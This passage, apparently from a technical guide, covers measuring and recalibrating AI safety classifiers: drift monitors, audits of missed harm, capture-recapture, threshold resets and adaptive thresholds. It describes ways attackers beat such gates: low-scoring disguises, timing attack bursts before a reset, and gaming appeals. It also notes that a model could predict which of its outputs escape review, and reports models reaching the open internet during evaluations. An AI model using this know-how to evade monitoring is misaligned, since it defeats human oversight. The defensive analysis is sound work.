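Real attacks are usually a small part of the traffic. In the bell-curve example, the gap between the harmful and harmless curves is 0.866, so if 20% of traffic turned harmful, D would rise by about 0.17. If the base rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, D would rise by less than 0.001.

Leong simulated streams with steady contamination at rates from 4% to 30%, modeled on DeBERTa's scores. The KS monitor needed 20% contamination to detect it in at least 80% of streams, with an average delay of 365 items. CUSUM did so at 4%, the lowest rate tested, with a delay of 931 items. At 12%, CUSUM's delay was 88 items, while the KS monitor detected contamination in 55% of streams, with a delay of 1,421 items.

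These figures come from 20 artificial streams at each contamination rate, with every monitor started when the contamination began. CUSUM looks better for detecting a low rate of harmful traffic, but 4% is still 40 times a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

A larger reference helps too. In a test where contamination rose gradually to 30%, the KS monitor detected the drift in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. The larger reference had less sampling error, so the threshold could be 0.187 instead of 0.292.

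Harmless variety causes the opposite problem, false alarms. Leong collected 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and used them to test a KS monitor calibrated on only one of those sources. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. CUSUM's result is unclear, because its false alarm rate hardly changed in one run and reached 100% in another, and Leong couldn't reconcile the two results.

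### Misses that leave no trace

A score monitor rarely detects the inputs that matter most to a safety gate, which are harmful ones with low scores. Leong streamed 22 attack prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised no alarm in 38 of 40 runs, even though four of the prompts had regained their high scores because shortening them had removed the attack text.

Drift is even harder to detect at a realistic base rate. Suppose a gate's misses double from 20 to 40 in a million items. At most 20 scores in a million have changed, so no point on the score distribution moves by more than 0.002 percentage points. Even with a perfectly known reference, the window would need about 4.6 billion scores for D to distinguish a gap that small from chance. At a million items a day, that is more than 12 years of traffic.

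Counting flags is more sensitive, but not sensitive enough to detect the 20 extra misses. If those are items the gate used to catch, the daily flags in the bell-curve example fall from about 10,740 to 10,720. Chance moves that count by about 100 from day to day. A drop in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.998% would cause the same fall.

Score monitors are much better at catching a change in the detector, because such a change also moves the scores of harmless items. The model update that lowered every score by one standard deviation looked like an improvement to users and reviewers, but it opened a gap of 0.38 between the old and new score distributions. A KS monitor with a window of 100 would probably raise an alarm within a few hundred items. This may be the best reason for an operator who updates models often to have a monitor.

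### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and try to estimate a classifier's accuracy. The obvious estimate, its average stated confidence, can be too high. In Sahoo and colleagues' noise test, average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, while accuracy fell to 52%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes **average thresholded confidence**. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of a labelled set, the operator finds the confidence level that 10% of that set falls below. If 18% of live items then fall below that level, the estimated error rate is 18%. The items below that level needn't be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the share below it and the true error rate rise and fall together.

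They often do. Across natural variations of the ImageNet photographs, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The method was off by 7.1 points on toxic comments, and by 6.6 to 18.3 points when the new data contained subgroups missing from training, such as unfamiliar breeds of a familiar animal.

Even the best of these is far too coarse for a safety gate. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a gate that misses every harmful item loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The method also fails in a dangerous direction, because an attack with a confidently safe score falls above the line and counts as correct.

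An operator can also train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) did this in *CorrectGuard* for services whose privacy rules forbid people from reading the traffic. Their evaluator takes an input and a guard model's decision, and predicts whether the decision is correct. They tested it on three guard models and 13 public datasets, each time using a dataset left out of the evaluator's examples.

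The strongest evaluators were versions of GPT-5.4 given ten labelled examples. The weakest guard model was right 58% of the time, and the best of these evaluators correctly judged 84% of its decisions as right or wrong. That is about 25 points better than assuming every decision was right. For the other two guard models, the largest gains over that assumption were 11 and 14 points.

With only two labels, though, predicting that "safe" is wrong is the same as answering "unsafe". The evaluator is therefore a second guard model, and much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better than the first. The evaluator can also miss the same cases as the first model.

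The trained evaluators that gave probabilities were good at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be wrong, with AUROCs of up to 0.78, so they could help to pick items for a closer check. But the probabilities were poor estimates of accuracy. Even the best-calibrated evaluator's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 points on average, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the scores to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy. The estimates would be much worse if harm were rare. An evaluator that mislabelled 1% of harmless items would produce about 10,000 false misses per million items, compared with 250 real ones in the bell-curve example.

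*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that only raises an alarm when harmful shift occurs. A second model predicts the size of each error, and the monitor tracks the share of items with a high predicted error. On tables of house prices, bicycle rentals, credit records and health data, even weak error predictors separated large errors from small ones fairly well. The limit on false alarms holds only if the share of items wrongly predicted to have large errors does not rise. New harmless traffic that looks suspicious is one of the most common shifts a gate faces, and it would break this condition.

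### The same traffic with two different miss rates

All these methods assume something about the shift that unlabelled data can't confirm. Suppose a control set has 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and a gate flags 170 items, including 80 of the harmful ones. Later it flags 240 of every 1,000 live items. The table gives two explanations that fit the new traffic equally well.

| Per 1,000 items | Control set | Live, if harm became more common | Live, if high-scoring items became more common |
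|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 240 | 240 |
| Harmful | 100 | 200 | 131 |
| False positives | 90 | 80 | 127 |
| Missed | 20 | 40 | 18 |

The middle explanation is label shift, in which harmful and harmless items are each as likely to be flagged as before. The one on the right is covariate shift, in which flagged and unflagged items each contain the same share of harm as before. Misses double under label shift and fall slightly under covariate shift. The operator sees the same 240 flags either way, so any method that gives the right answer in one case must give the wrong answer in the other.

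Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even someone who knows the labelled control distribution and the unlabelled live distribution exactly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule for labelling the live items. Without any assumptions, the gate in the table could be missing anywhere from 0 to 760 harmful items per 1,000 items, since any item it let through might be harmful. Collecting more unlabelled traffic doesn't narrow that range.

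### What labels add

Podkopaev and Ramdas use true labels, which may arrive late, to monitor the error rate directly. Their monitor keeps a lower bound on the live error rate that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the error rate on the control set plus a tolerance, so harmless changes don't trigger it. When they distorted handwritten digits in several ways, only moving the digit sideways or up and down consistently triggered the alarm. This reduced the classifier's performance the most, although a person would arguably consider it the mildest distortion.

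WATCH, a monitor from Prinster and colleagues, checks for any change in the pattern of prediction errors. In three tests where the relationship between inputs and labels changed, it raised an alarm after an average of 115 to 192 items, compared with 475 to 813 for the comparable version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method.

WATCH's main martingale needs the true label of every item it tests, so WATCH is not a label-free alternative. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far for WATCH to adapt. If only the main one does, the likelier cause is a change in what the labels mean, such as a new definition of harm. When the inputs change only mildly, WATCH avoids an unnecessary alarm by reweighting the control data using density ratios, which collapsed for three of Leong's four safety classifiers.

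If reviewers label only the items the gate flags, either monitor can detect a fall in precision, but neither can detect misses. Detecting misses requires labels from an audit of the items the gate let through.

### What to do after an alarm

The first check is whether the detector has changed. The operator can rerun the original control prompts through the gate and compare their scores with the stored ones. If the scores have moved, something in the model or the software has changed, and the traffic may be the same as before. This check takes minutes and needs no new labels.

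If the old prompts still get their old scores, the traffic has changed. Grouping recent items by language, length or customer may show where the new scores come from. A reviewer can then read a sample from that group, including items that the gate let through. Where privacy rules forbid human review, a stronger model could read the sample instead, with the same risk of shared blind spots as in CorrectGuard.

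Leong recommends treating alarms caused by drifting harmless traffic as triage signals, not as grounds for automatic enforcement. The same caution applies to changing the threshold, because a wave of harmless chemistry homework and a wave of crude attacks can raise scores by the same amount. Raising the threshold would be reasonable for the homework, but it would let more of the attacks through.

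## Counting misses among the items the gate let through

Most review teams read only what the gate flagged, because the flags are already in a queue. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the gate flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the harmful ones. A team that reads every flag will learn that the gate's precision is 0.8%. But it won't learn that the gate missed 20 harmful conversations, because the flags would be the same if the gate had missed 2,000.

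### Labels that follow the flags

Medical researchers have the same trouble with diagnostic tests, and they call it **verification bias**. The definitive test for a disease may be expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients whose first test was positive. If researchers calculate the first test's recall (which doctors call sensitivity) only from patients who had both tests, the result is too high, because many of the patients whose disease the first test missed never had the definitive one.

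Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a BMJ methods article, describes. It takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative first tests, and applies each share to everyone with that result. For a gate this gives

recall = F × h_F / (F × h_F + U × h_U),

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and h_F and h_U are the shares that reviewers found harmful in each group.

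The correction requires reviewing some unflagged items, and the choice of items to review must depend only on the gate's decision. If reviewers also favour accounts with a history of violations, even the measured precision can be wrong, because items from those accounts are probably harmful more often than other items with the same gate decision.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), concerns decisions that determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge grants bail. A gate has this problem whether it passes or blocks an item, since nobody checks whether the items it lets through were harmful, and nobody sees what users would have done with answers to the requests it blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for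 biased samples often don't work here, even when the data record everything that influenced the decision. Reweighting can give more weight to kinds of items that are rarely reviewed, but it can't correct for kinds that nobody reviews.

A more careful team might also read the 20,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 12 of the 20 misses are among them and the other 8 scored far lower. Half the people sending harmful requests then switch to a disguise that always gets a very low score.

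| | Before the disguise | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Just below the threshold | 12 | 6 |
| Far below the threshold | 8 | 54 |
| Recall among reviewed conversations | 87% | 87% |
| True recall | 80% | 40% |

Measured recall stays at 87% while true recall halves. The team sees confirmed cases fall from 92 to 46, but the same drop would occur if half the attackers had given up.

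### Auditing a million conversations

Reading a random sample of what the gate let through will probably find no misses if misses are rare. In the original example, the 20 misses are spread among 990,000 unflagged conversations, so a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.1 misses on average and would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Reading that sample at a minute per conversation would take ten people a full working day.

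Putting that result into the Begg-Greenes formula gives an estimated recall of 100%. If the audit finds one miss, the formula scales it up to 198 and the estimate drops to 29%. True recall is 80%, and an audit of this size can't produce an estimate close to it.

The team would have to read about 148,000 conversations from traffic with this miss rate to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the conversations all came from the same million, about 138,000 would be enough, because the team wouldn't read any of them twice. At 5,000 a day, either number would take about a month, and the attacks may have changed by then.

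Reading where misses are more likely helps a lot. With 12 misses among the 20,000 conversations just below the threshold, 5,000 random reviews there expect to find three, and have a 97% chance of finding at least one. But this sample no longer represents the traffic, so the team has to weight what it finds. If p_i is the chance that the audit picks conversation i, then

estimated misses = sum of 1 / p_i over the misses found.

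This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. A miss with a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as five if selected and zero if not, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the sampling is uneven, as long as the team knows every p_i and none of them is zero.

Suppose the team reviews 4,000 of the 20,000 conversations just below the threshold and 1,000 of the remaining 970,000. Each miss found near the threshold then counts as 5, and each one found further down counts as 970. Averaged over many such audits, the estimate is 12 + 8 = 20, which is correct. However, in more than 99% of audits the team will find none of the eight low-scoring misses, and the estimates from those audits will average only 12. When the team does find one, the estimate will jump to nearly 1,000.

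So an unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise far below the threshold. By the same binomial arithmetic that applies to small control sets, finding no misses in 1,000 reviews is consistent with up to about 2,900 misses among those 970,000 conversations, which would put the gate's recall below 3%. If the team had spread all 5,000 reviews evenly and found nothing, the limit would be about 590 misses. Concentrating reviews near the threshold finds more misses to learn from, while spreading them evenly is better for ruling out a large number of misses. A team can do some of both, and it can also select items by features other than the gate's score, such as language or account history, as long as it records each item's probability of selection.

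Anthropic samples unevenly when it looks for dangerous behaviour by its own models during internal use. According to rates quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covers 25% of potentially impactful tool calls from the most common coding setups, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and, less consistently, 0.02% of all traffic. An incident found only through the 0.2% sample would represent about 500 such incidents. A type of incident that happened ten times in that traffic would have a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

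Some internal traffic has no chance of being selected for review, and a model that understood the system well enough could in principle predict which. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. This would make evasion harder, and the weighted estimator also requires every output to have some chance of review.

The count of misses also depends on the quality of the reviews. Only about 50 of the sampled items reach a human each week, after a second stage of filtering that cut false positives by a factor of about 185. In two cases, that stage also removed most of the true positives. Weighting corrects for items the audit didn't sample, but not for harmful items it sampled and judged harmless.

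### Planting harmful items

Instead of searching for rare misses, an operator can send harmful test messages through the live system and count how many the gate flags. If it flags 160 of 200, its estimated recall on such messages is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 85%. This requires hardly any reviewing, while the random audit would give a less precise estimate even with 100,000 reviews.

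The result applies only to harm that resembles the planted items. In the disguise example, a team that kept planting the old attacks would still measure 80% recall after the true recall had dropped to 40%. Planting new red-team attacks and misses from recent incidents works better than reusing the original control set, but the team still can't plant attacks it hasn't thought of.

The planted items also have to enter the system where real users' messages do, with the same formatting and through accounts that the gate doesn't treat differently. They should be kept out of the detector's training data, or the test will increasingly measure memorization. Done properly, planting checks everything between the user and the decision, including software that might skip the gate or discard its score. A handful of items is enough for this. If a gate normally catches 80% of them, the probability that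 five in a row get through by chance is about 1 in 3,000.

### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing a first catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. An operator can use a similar **capture-recapture** method with a second detector, using real harmful traffic instead of planted items.

Suppose that the gate catches 80 harmful conversations, a second detector catches 50, and 40 are in both groups. The gate caught 40 of the second detector's 50, so its estimated recall is 80%. The estimated total is

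gate's catches × second detector's catches / caught by both = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100,

which leaves 20 misses. Ten of those are conversations that the second detector found and the gate didn't. The other ten are an inference about harm that neither detector found. With only 50 conversations to compare, the 95% interval for recall is about 67% to 89%.

Reviewers have to check each conversation the second detector flags, or its false positives will count as misses by the gate. If the detector flags 1% of harmless traffic, reviewers will have to read about 9,900 more conversations.

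The calculation assumes that a harmful item the second detector catches is no more likely than any other to be caught by the gate. This usually isn't true, because two detectors trained on similar public datasets tend to catch the same blunt requests and miss the same stories and translations. If both caught 48 of the same items instead of 40, the gate's estimated recall would be 96% and the estimated number of misses would fall from 20 to about 3. The estimate would improve because the second detector found fewer of the gate's misses, even though the gate itself was no better.

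Differences in item difficulty are enough to inflate the recall estimated from two detectors' overlap, even when the detectors have nothing else in common. Take 50 easy harmful items and 50 hard ones, and let each detector independently catch 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. Each catches 60 in total, and both catch the same 45. The estimated recall is 45/60, or 75%, but the true recall is 60%, so the estimate includes only 20 of each detector's 40 misses.

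Comparing detectors with opposite strengths overestimates the number of misses. This would happen with Tehabsim and colleagues' perplexity detector, which caught attack suffixes that the internal detectors missed. For a safety gate, overestimating misses is better than underestimating them, which is a reason to choose a second detector that works as differently as possible from the first. With a third detector, an operator can estimate some of the dependence between pairs, but the data still won't reveal a kind of harm that all three miss.

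### Reports and investigations

Some misses are discovered because somebody gets hurt or notices something odd. The person who sent a harmful request is unlikely to report it, so reports come mostly from victims and bystanders and overrepresent harms with a visible victim, such as scams. Someone quietly collecting advice on growing a pathogen may go unreported until it is too late to prevent harm.

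Companies also look for misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Investigators can follow an account for weeks, while an audit usually judges one conversation at a time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic caught several attacks involving compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. An auditor who read only one of those requests could have correctly judged it harmless.

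Misses found through investigation are often the most informative ones an operator will find, because they show what real attackers do. They can't be used to estimate a miss rate, because nobody knows the probability p_i that each case would be discovered, so the cases can't be weighted by 1/p_i. A rise in discoveries can mean more harm or just more investigators.

After an incident, a company may search everything it has stored. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Searching every transcript eliminates sampling error, but at that scale nearly all of the review has to be automated, and the software has its own miss rate.

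### When outcomes are known anyway

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, has a model that works much like a safety gate. It scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The difference is that patients who have sepsis usually become visibly ill whether or not an alert fired, so researchers can go back through everyone's records and count the misses.

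*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) counted the sepsis cases a model missed across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. Sepsis developed in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them, a recall of 33%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. Its AUROC was 0.63.

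Hospital staff who looked only at the alerts would have seen that about 12% were right, which is tolerable for an early warning, but not that two-thirds of the sepsis cases were missing. A small audit of the hospitalizations without an alert would have revealed this, because about 5.4% of them involved sepsis. Reading 100 of those records would have turned up about five misses. In the example with a million conversations, misses are about 2,700 times rarer.

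Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold is a reasonable answer to alert fatigue, but it could only have lowered the recall of 33%. The two sides also disagreed about which cases to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

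Later studies of the first version mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and includes studies that used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer et al., 2024) measured a recall of 14.7% within six hours at the threshold of 6 in two Houston emergency departments. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

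Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. They found that it performed better than the first version in all four. For each system, they also identified the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

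| Health system | Threshold for 60% recall | False positive rate | Precision | AUROC | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 | 30% |
| Oregon | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 | 15% |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 | 20% |

Reaching the same recall required a threshold of 14 in one place and 37 in another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Part of the difference may come from the tuning, which gave each system a slightly different model, but knowing this doesn't help a hospital that borrows a threshold.

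Recall also depends on what the researchers count. At these thresholds the model flagged 60% of septic patients at some point before they met the criteria for sepsis, but only 25% to 44% of the individual scores from the four hours before they met the criteria were above the threshold. Two operators using the same gate could report recall figures that differ by as much if one counts conversations and the other counts messages.

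Even here the labels aren't fully independent of the alerts. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated was counted as not having it. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order the tests that then confirm it, which would inflate the model's accuracy. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the new version arrived, which suggests that this inflation was small, but we can't tell from those rates how many cases both the doctors and the model missed.

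The last column of the table shows a different kind of miss. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour. They made up 30% of all cases at Michigan, and no threshold could have caught them. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means warning about only 42% of the patients with sepsis.

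### Traffic that never reaches the gate

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap of this kind. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, puts this traffic at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The contractors were vetted by their employers, not by Anthropic, and Anthropic wrote that someone intent on harm could probably have been hired.

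The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no case ever reached a reviewer. None of this would have shown up in the gate's false positive rate, its recall on a control set, or a drift alarm on its scores. All of those describe items that the gate handles. The recall of the system as a whole is

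share of harmful items that reach the gate × recall on those items,

and the first factor was zero for this traffic.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent through these platforms during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming had produced all but 62 of the rest. According to ai.rud.is, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. This is fairly reassuring because the search covered every message, but Sonnet 5 may have missed harm that someone tried to disguise. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz agrees with the company's main worry, that there are probably other gaps like this one.

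An operator can look for such gaps by comparing how many exchanges the model answered on each route into it with how many the gate scored. Planted items also work, and Anthropic already had some. Of the 1,197 transcripts, 378 came from red-teamers trying to get harmful answers out of the model. A working gate should have flagged many of them, but this gate recorded no flags on that route for eleven months.

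## Resetting the threshold

If a gate flags too much or misses too much, an operator can often fix it by moving the threshold, which takes minutes and needs no retraining. But moving the threshold doesn't change how the gate ranks items, and choosing a good threshold requires the right data.

### What each kind of data can repair

An operator can reset the threshold using only recent harmless traffic, which is the easiest data to get. The operator scores a few thousand recent harmless items with the current detector and moves the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. This returns the false positive rate to about 1%, whatever caused the scores to shift. The effect on recall depends on the cause, as the two bell curves show.

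| What changed | False positive rate and recall before the reset | New threshold | False positive rate and recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update lowers every score by 1 | 0.04%, 37% | 1.33 | 1%, 75% |
| Model update raises every score by 0.5 | 3.4%, 88% | 2.83 | 1%, 75% |
| New harmless traffic: harmless mean rises to 0.5 | 3.4%, 75% | 2.83 | 1%, 57% |
| New kinds of harm: harmful mean falls to 2 | 1%, 37% | 2.33 | 1%, 37% |

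When an update moves every score by the same amount, resetting the threshold to the new quantile repairs the gate completely. The updates that Shire and Kim tested hardly changed the AUROC, so a reset should have undone most of the damage. When new harmless traffic scores closer to harmful traffic, the reset lowers recall, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with prompts from real users. When only the harmful items have changed, the quantile doesn't change and the gate still misses 63% of them.

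Unlabelled traffic is enough to correct for a new base rate, provided that nothing else has changed. If a gate flags a share r of harmful items and a share f of harmless ones, it flags q = πr + (1 − π)f of all traffic. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

This is the two-class form of black-box label-shift correction, which needs only the gate's decisions. The earlier gate flagged 240 of every 1,000 live items, with r at 80% and f at 10%, so the formula gives a base rate of 20%. That estimate is correct if harm became more common, but if high-scoring items of every kind became more common, the true figure was 13.1%.

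Saerens and colleagues (2002) use the detector's probabilities instead. Their method rescales each probability to fit a guess at the new base rate, averages the results to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This uses more of the information in the scores, but it gives inaccurate estimates if the probabilities are badly calibrated.

Neither method works well when harm is rare. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the operator believes f is 1%. If f is really 1.1%, the black-box formula gives more than twice the true base rate, and if f is really 0.9%, the estimate is negative. A control set of 200 is far too small to estimate f that precisely.

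A new base rate requires a new threshold only if the operator chose the old one by weighing misses against false positives. If a miss is 84 times as bad as a false positive and the share of harmful items doubles to 1 in 500, the best threshold falls from 2.33 to 2.10. The gate then catches 82% of harmful items and flags 1.8% of harmless ones.

With recent labels for both classes, the operator can measure both error rates at every threshold and pick the one with the lowest expected loss. The harmful labels have to include items the detector missed, found through audits or investigations. Even then, resetting the threshold may help very little. In the last row of the table, where the harmful mean fell to 2, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is 2.24, which raises recall only from 37% to 41%. The operator then has to retrain the detector on the new kinds of harm. Retraining changes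 the scores, so it also requires a new threshold.

### Better probabilities, same ranking

Temperature scaling adjusts a detector's probabilities but does not recalibrate the gate. Many detectors compute a logit z and convert it to a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling first divides z by a constant T, which the operator chooses so that the probabilities fit a labelled set as well as possible. With T = 2, a logit of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%.

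Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the AUROC and the available combinations of false positive rate and recall stay the same. A threshold of 0.90 before scaling flags the same items as a threshold of 0.75 after scaling with T = 2, because both correspond to an unscaled logit of about 2.2. An operator who scales the probabilities but leaves the threshold at 0.90 will flag only items with unscaled logits above about 4.4, which will unintentionally lower recall.

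Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. All six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but changed none of the decisions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after scaling.

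A temperature that fits one kind of traffic may not fit another. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that on jailbreak prompts the guard model WildGuard had a high F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but a calibration error of 34.9%. They tried temperature scaling and two other corrections on nine guard models. Labelled examples from the same domain helped, but no single method fully solved the problem.

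### Harmful items in the harmless data

Few operators have someone read thousands of recent items before each reset. Because harm is rare, they may instead treat all recent traffic as harmless. Suppose 0.5% of this traffic is harmful and scores very high. The top 1% of scores then includes all of these items and only about 0.5% of the harmless ones. The threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.57, and recall on ordinary harmful items drops from 75% to 67%.

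The effect is a little smaller if the hidden harmful items follow the usual bell curve, because some of them score below the threshold.

| Harmful share of the "harmless" data | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2.36 | 0.9% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 2.48 | 0.7% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.1% | 45% |

In every row the gate flags 1% of the recalibration data, as the operator intended, so a reset can hide a failure. If attacks grow to 2% of traffic, the old threshold flags about 2.5% of all items. If the operator mistakes this increase for harmless drift and resets the threshold, the flag rate returns to 1%, but the gate lets through more than half of the attacks. Someone who knew the reset schedule could cause this on purpose by sending a burst of obvious attacks just before a reset.

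Throwing out everything the old gate flagged causes the opposite problem. The remaining scores all lie below the old threshold, so the new one has to be lower. The false positive rate is about 2% after one such reset and about 3% after two, and it keeps rising with each further reset.

A better safeguard is to read the items that determine the threshold. With 10,000 recent items and a 1% target, those are roughly the 100 highest-scoring. If 0.5% of the data is harmful, about 35 of those 100 will be harmful, which a reviewer would notice. Removing them lowers the threshold, so the reviewer also has to check the items that are newly above it.

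The operator should also keep a fixed set of harmful examples and reject any new threshold that catches too few of them. Suppose the old threshold caught 150 of 200 and the new one catches 140. With the same detector, raising the threshold can only lose items, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The operator can read the ten lost items to see what the new threshold misses. The operator should add confirmed misses to the set as they turn up, but keep the original examples in a separate group so that results stay comparable.

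### Moving the threshold after every item

An operator who learns quickly whether each decision was right can adjust the threshold continuously. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes a rule for doing this that requires no assumption about how the data change.

For a gate that limits false positives, let α be the target rate and α_t the rate that the gate uses for the t-th harmless item. The threshold is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the harmless control scores. Let err_t be 1 if the gate flags the item and 0 if it doesn't. The update is

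α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. Each false positive lowers α_t and so raises the threshold, while each correct decision lowers the threshold very slightly.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 with a target error rate of 10%. The same step size gives odd results with a 1% target, as the table shows for a sequence of five harmless items, three of which the gate wrongly flags.

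| Harmless item | α_t | Threshold | Flagged? | α_(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000% | 2.33 | Yes | 0.505% |
| 2 | 0.505% | 2.57 | No | 0.510% |
| 3 | 0.510% | 2.57 | Yes | 0.015% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 3.62 | Yes | −0.480% |
| 5 | −0.480% | None | No | −0.475% |

When α_t is negative, the threshold is infinite and the gate flags nothing. Each correct decision adds 0.005 percentage points to α_t, so the gate stays off for about 96 harmless items. Any attack that arrives in the meantime gets through.

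This shutdown is also the reason the guarantee works. While α_t is below zero the gate can't make a false positive, so α_t can only rise, and it never falls below −γ. By the same argument, it never exceeds 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T items gives

total false positives = αT + (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / γ.

With these settings, the last term can't exceed 3. No matter how the traffic changes, the number of harmless items the gate wrongly flags will exceed 1% of the total by at most three. Gibbs and Candès state a looser bound that also limits how few errors there can be, and here it allows the number to be up to 199 above or below that 1%.

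The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, describes it as weaker than ordinary conformal coverage. A gate that flagged every request for one hour in a hundred and nothing in the other 99 would meet a 1% target. A smaller step size avoids these sudden shutdowns but makes the gate slower to adapt. With γ at 0.0001, the gate would need several thousand harmless items to recover from the half-point rise in the harmless mean.

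The method can work well in practice. Gibbs and Candès applied it to forecasts of share-price volatility and showed results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed method clearly failed on them. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from its 90% target, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive version's coverage differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce.

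A safety gate's operator doesn't learn of every error the next day, as someone forecasting share prices does. To limit false positives, reviewers would have to check every flag, though the operator could assume that nearly everything else is harmless. To limit misses, they would need to find the harmful items that the gate let through. Relying on user appeals to identify errors would be risky, because an attacker who won an appeal would raise the threshold for everyone.

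### Learning from one label in twenty

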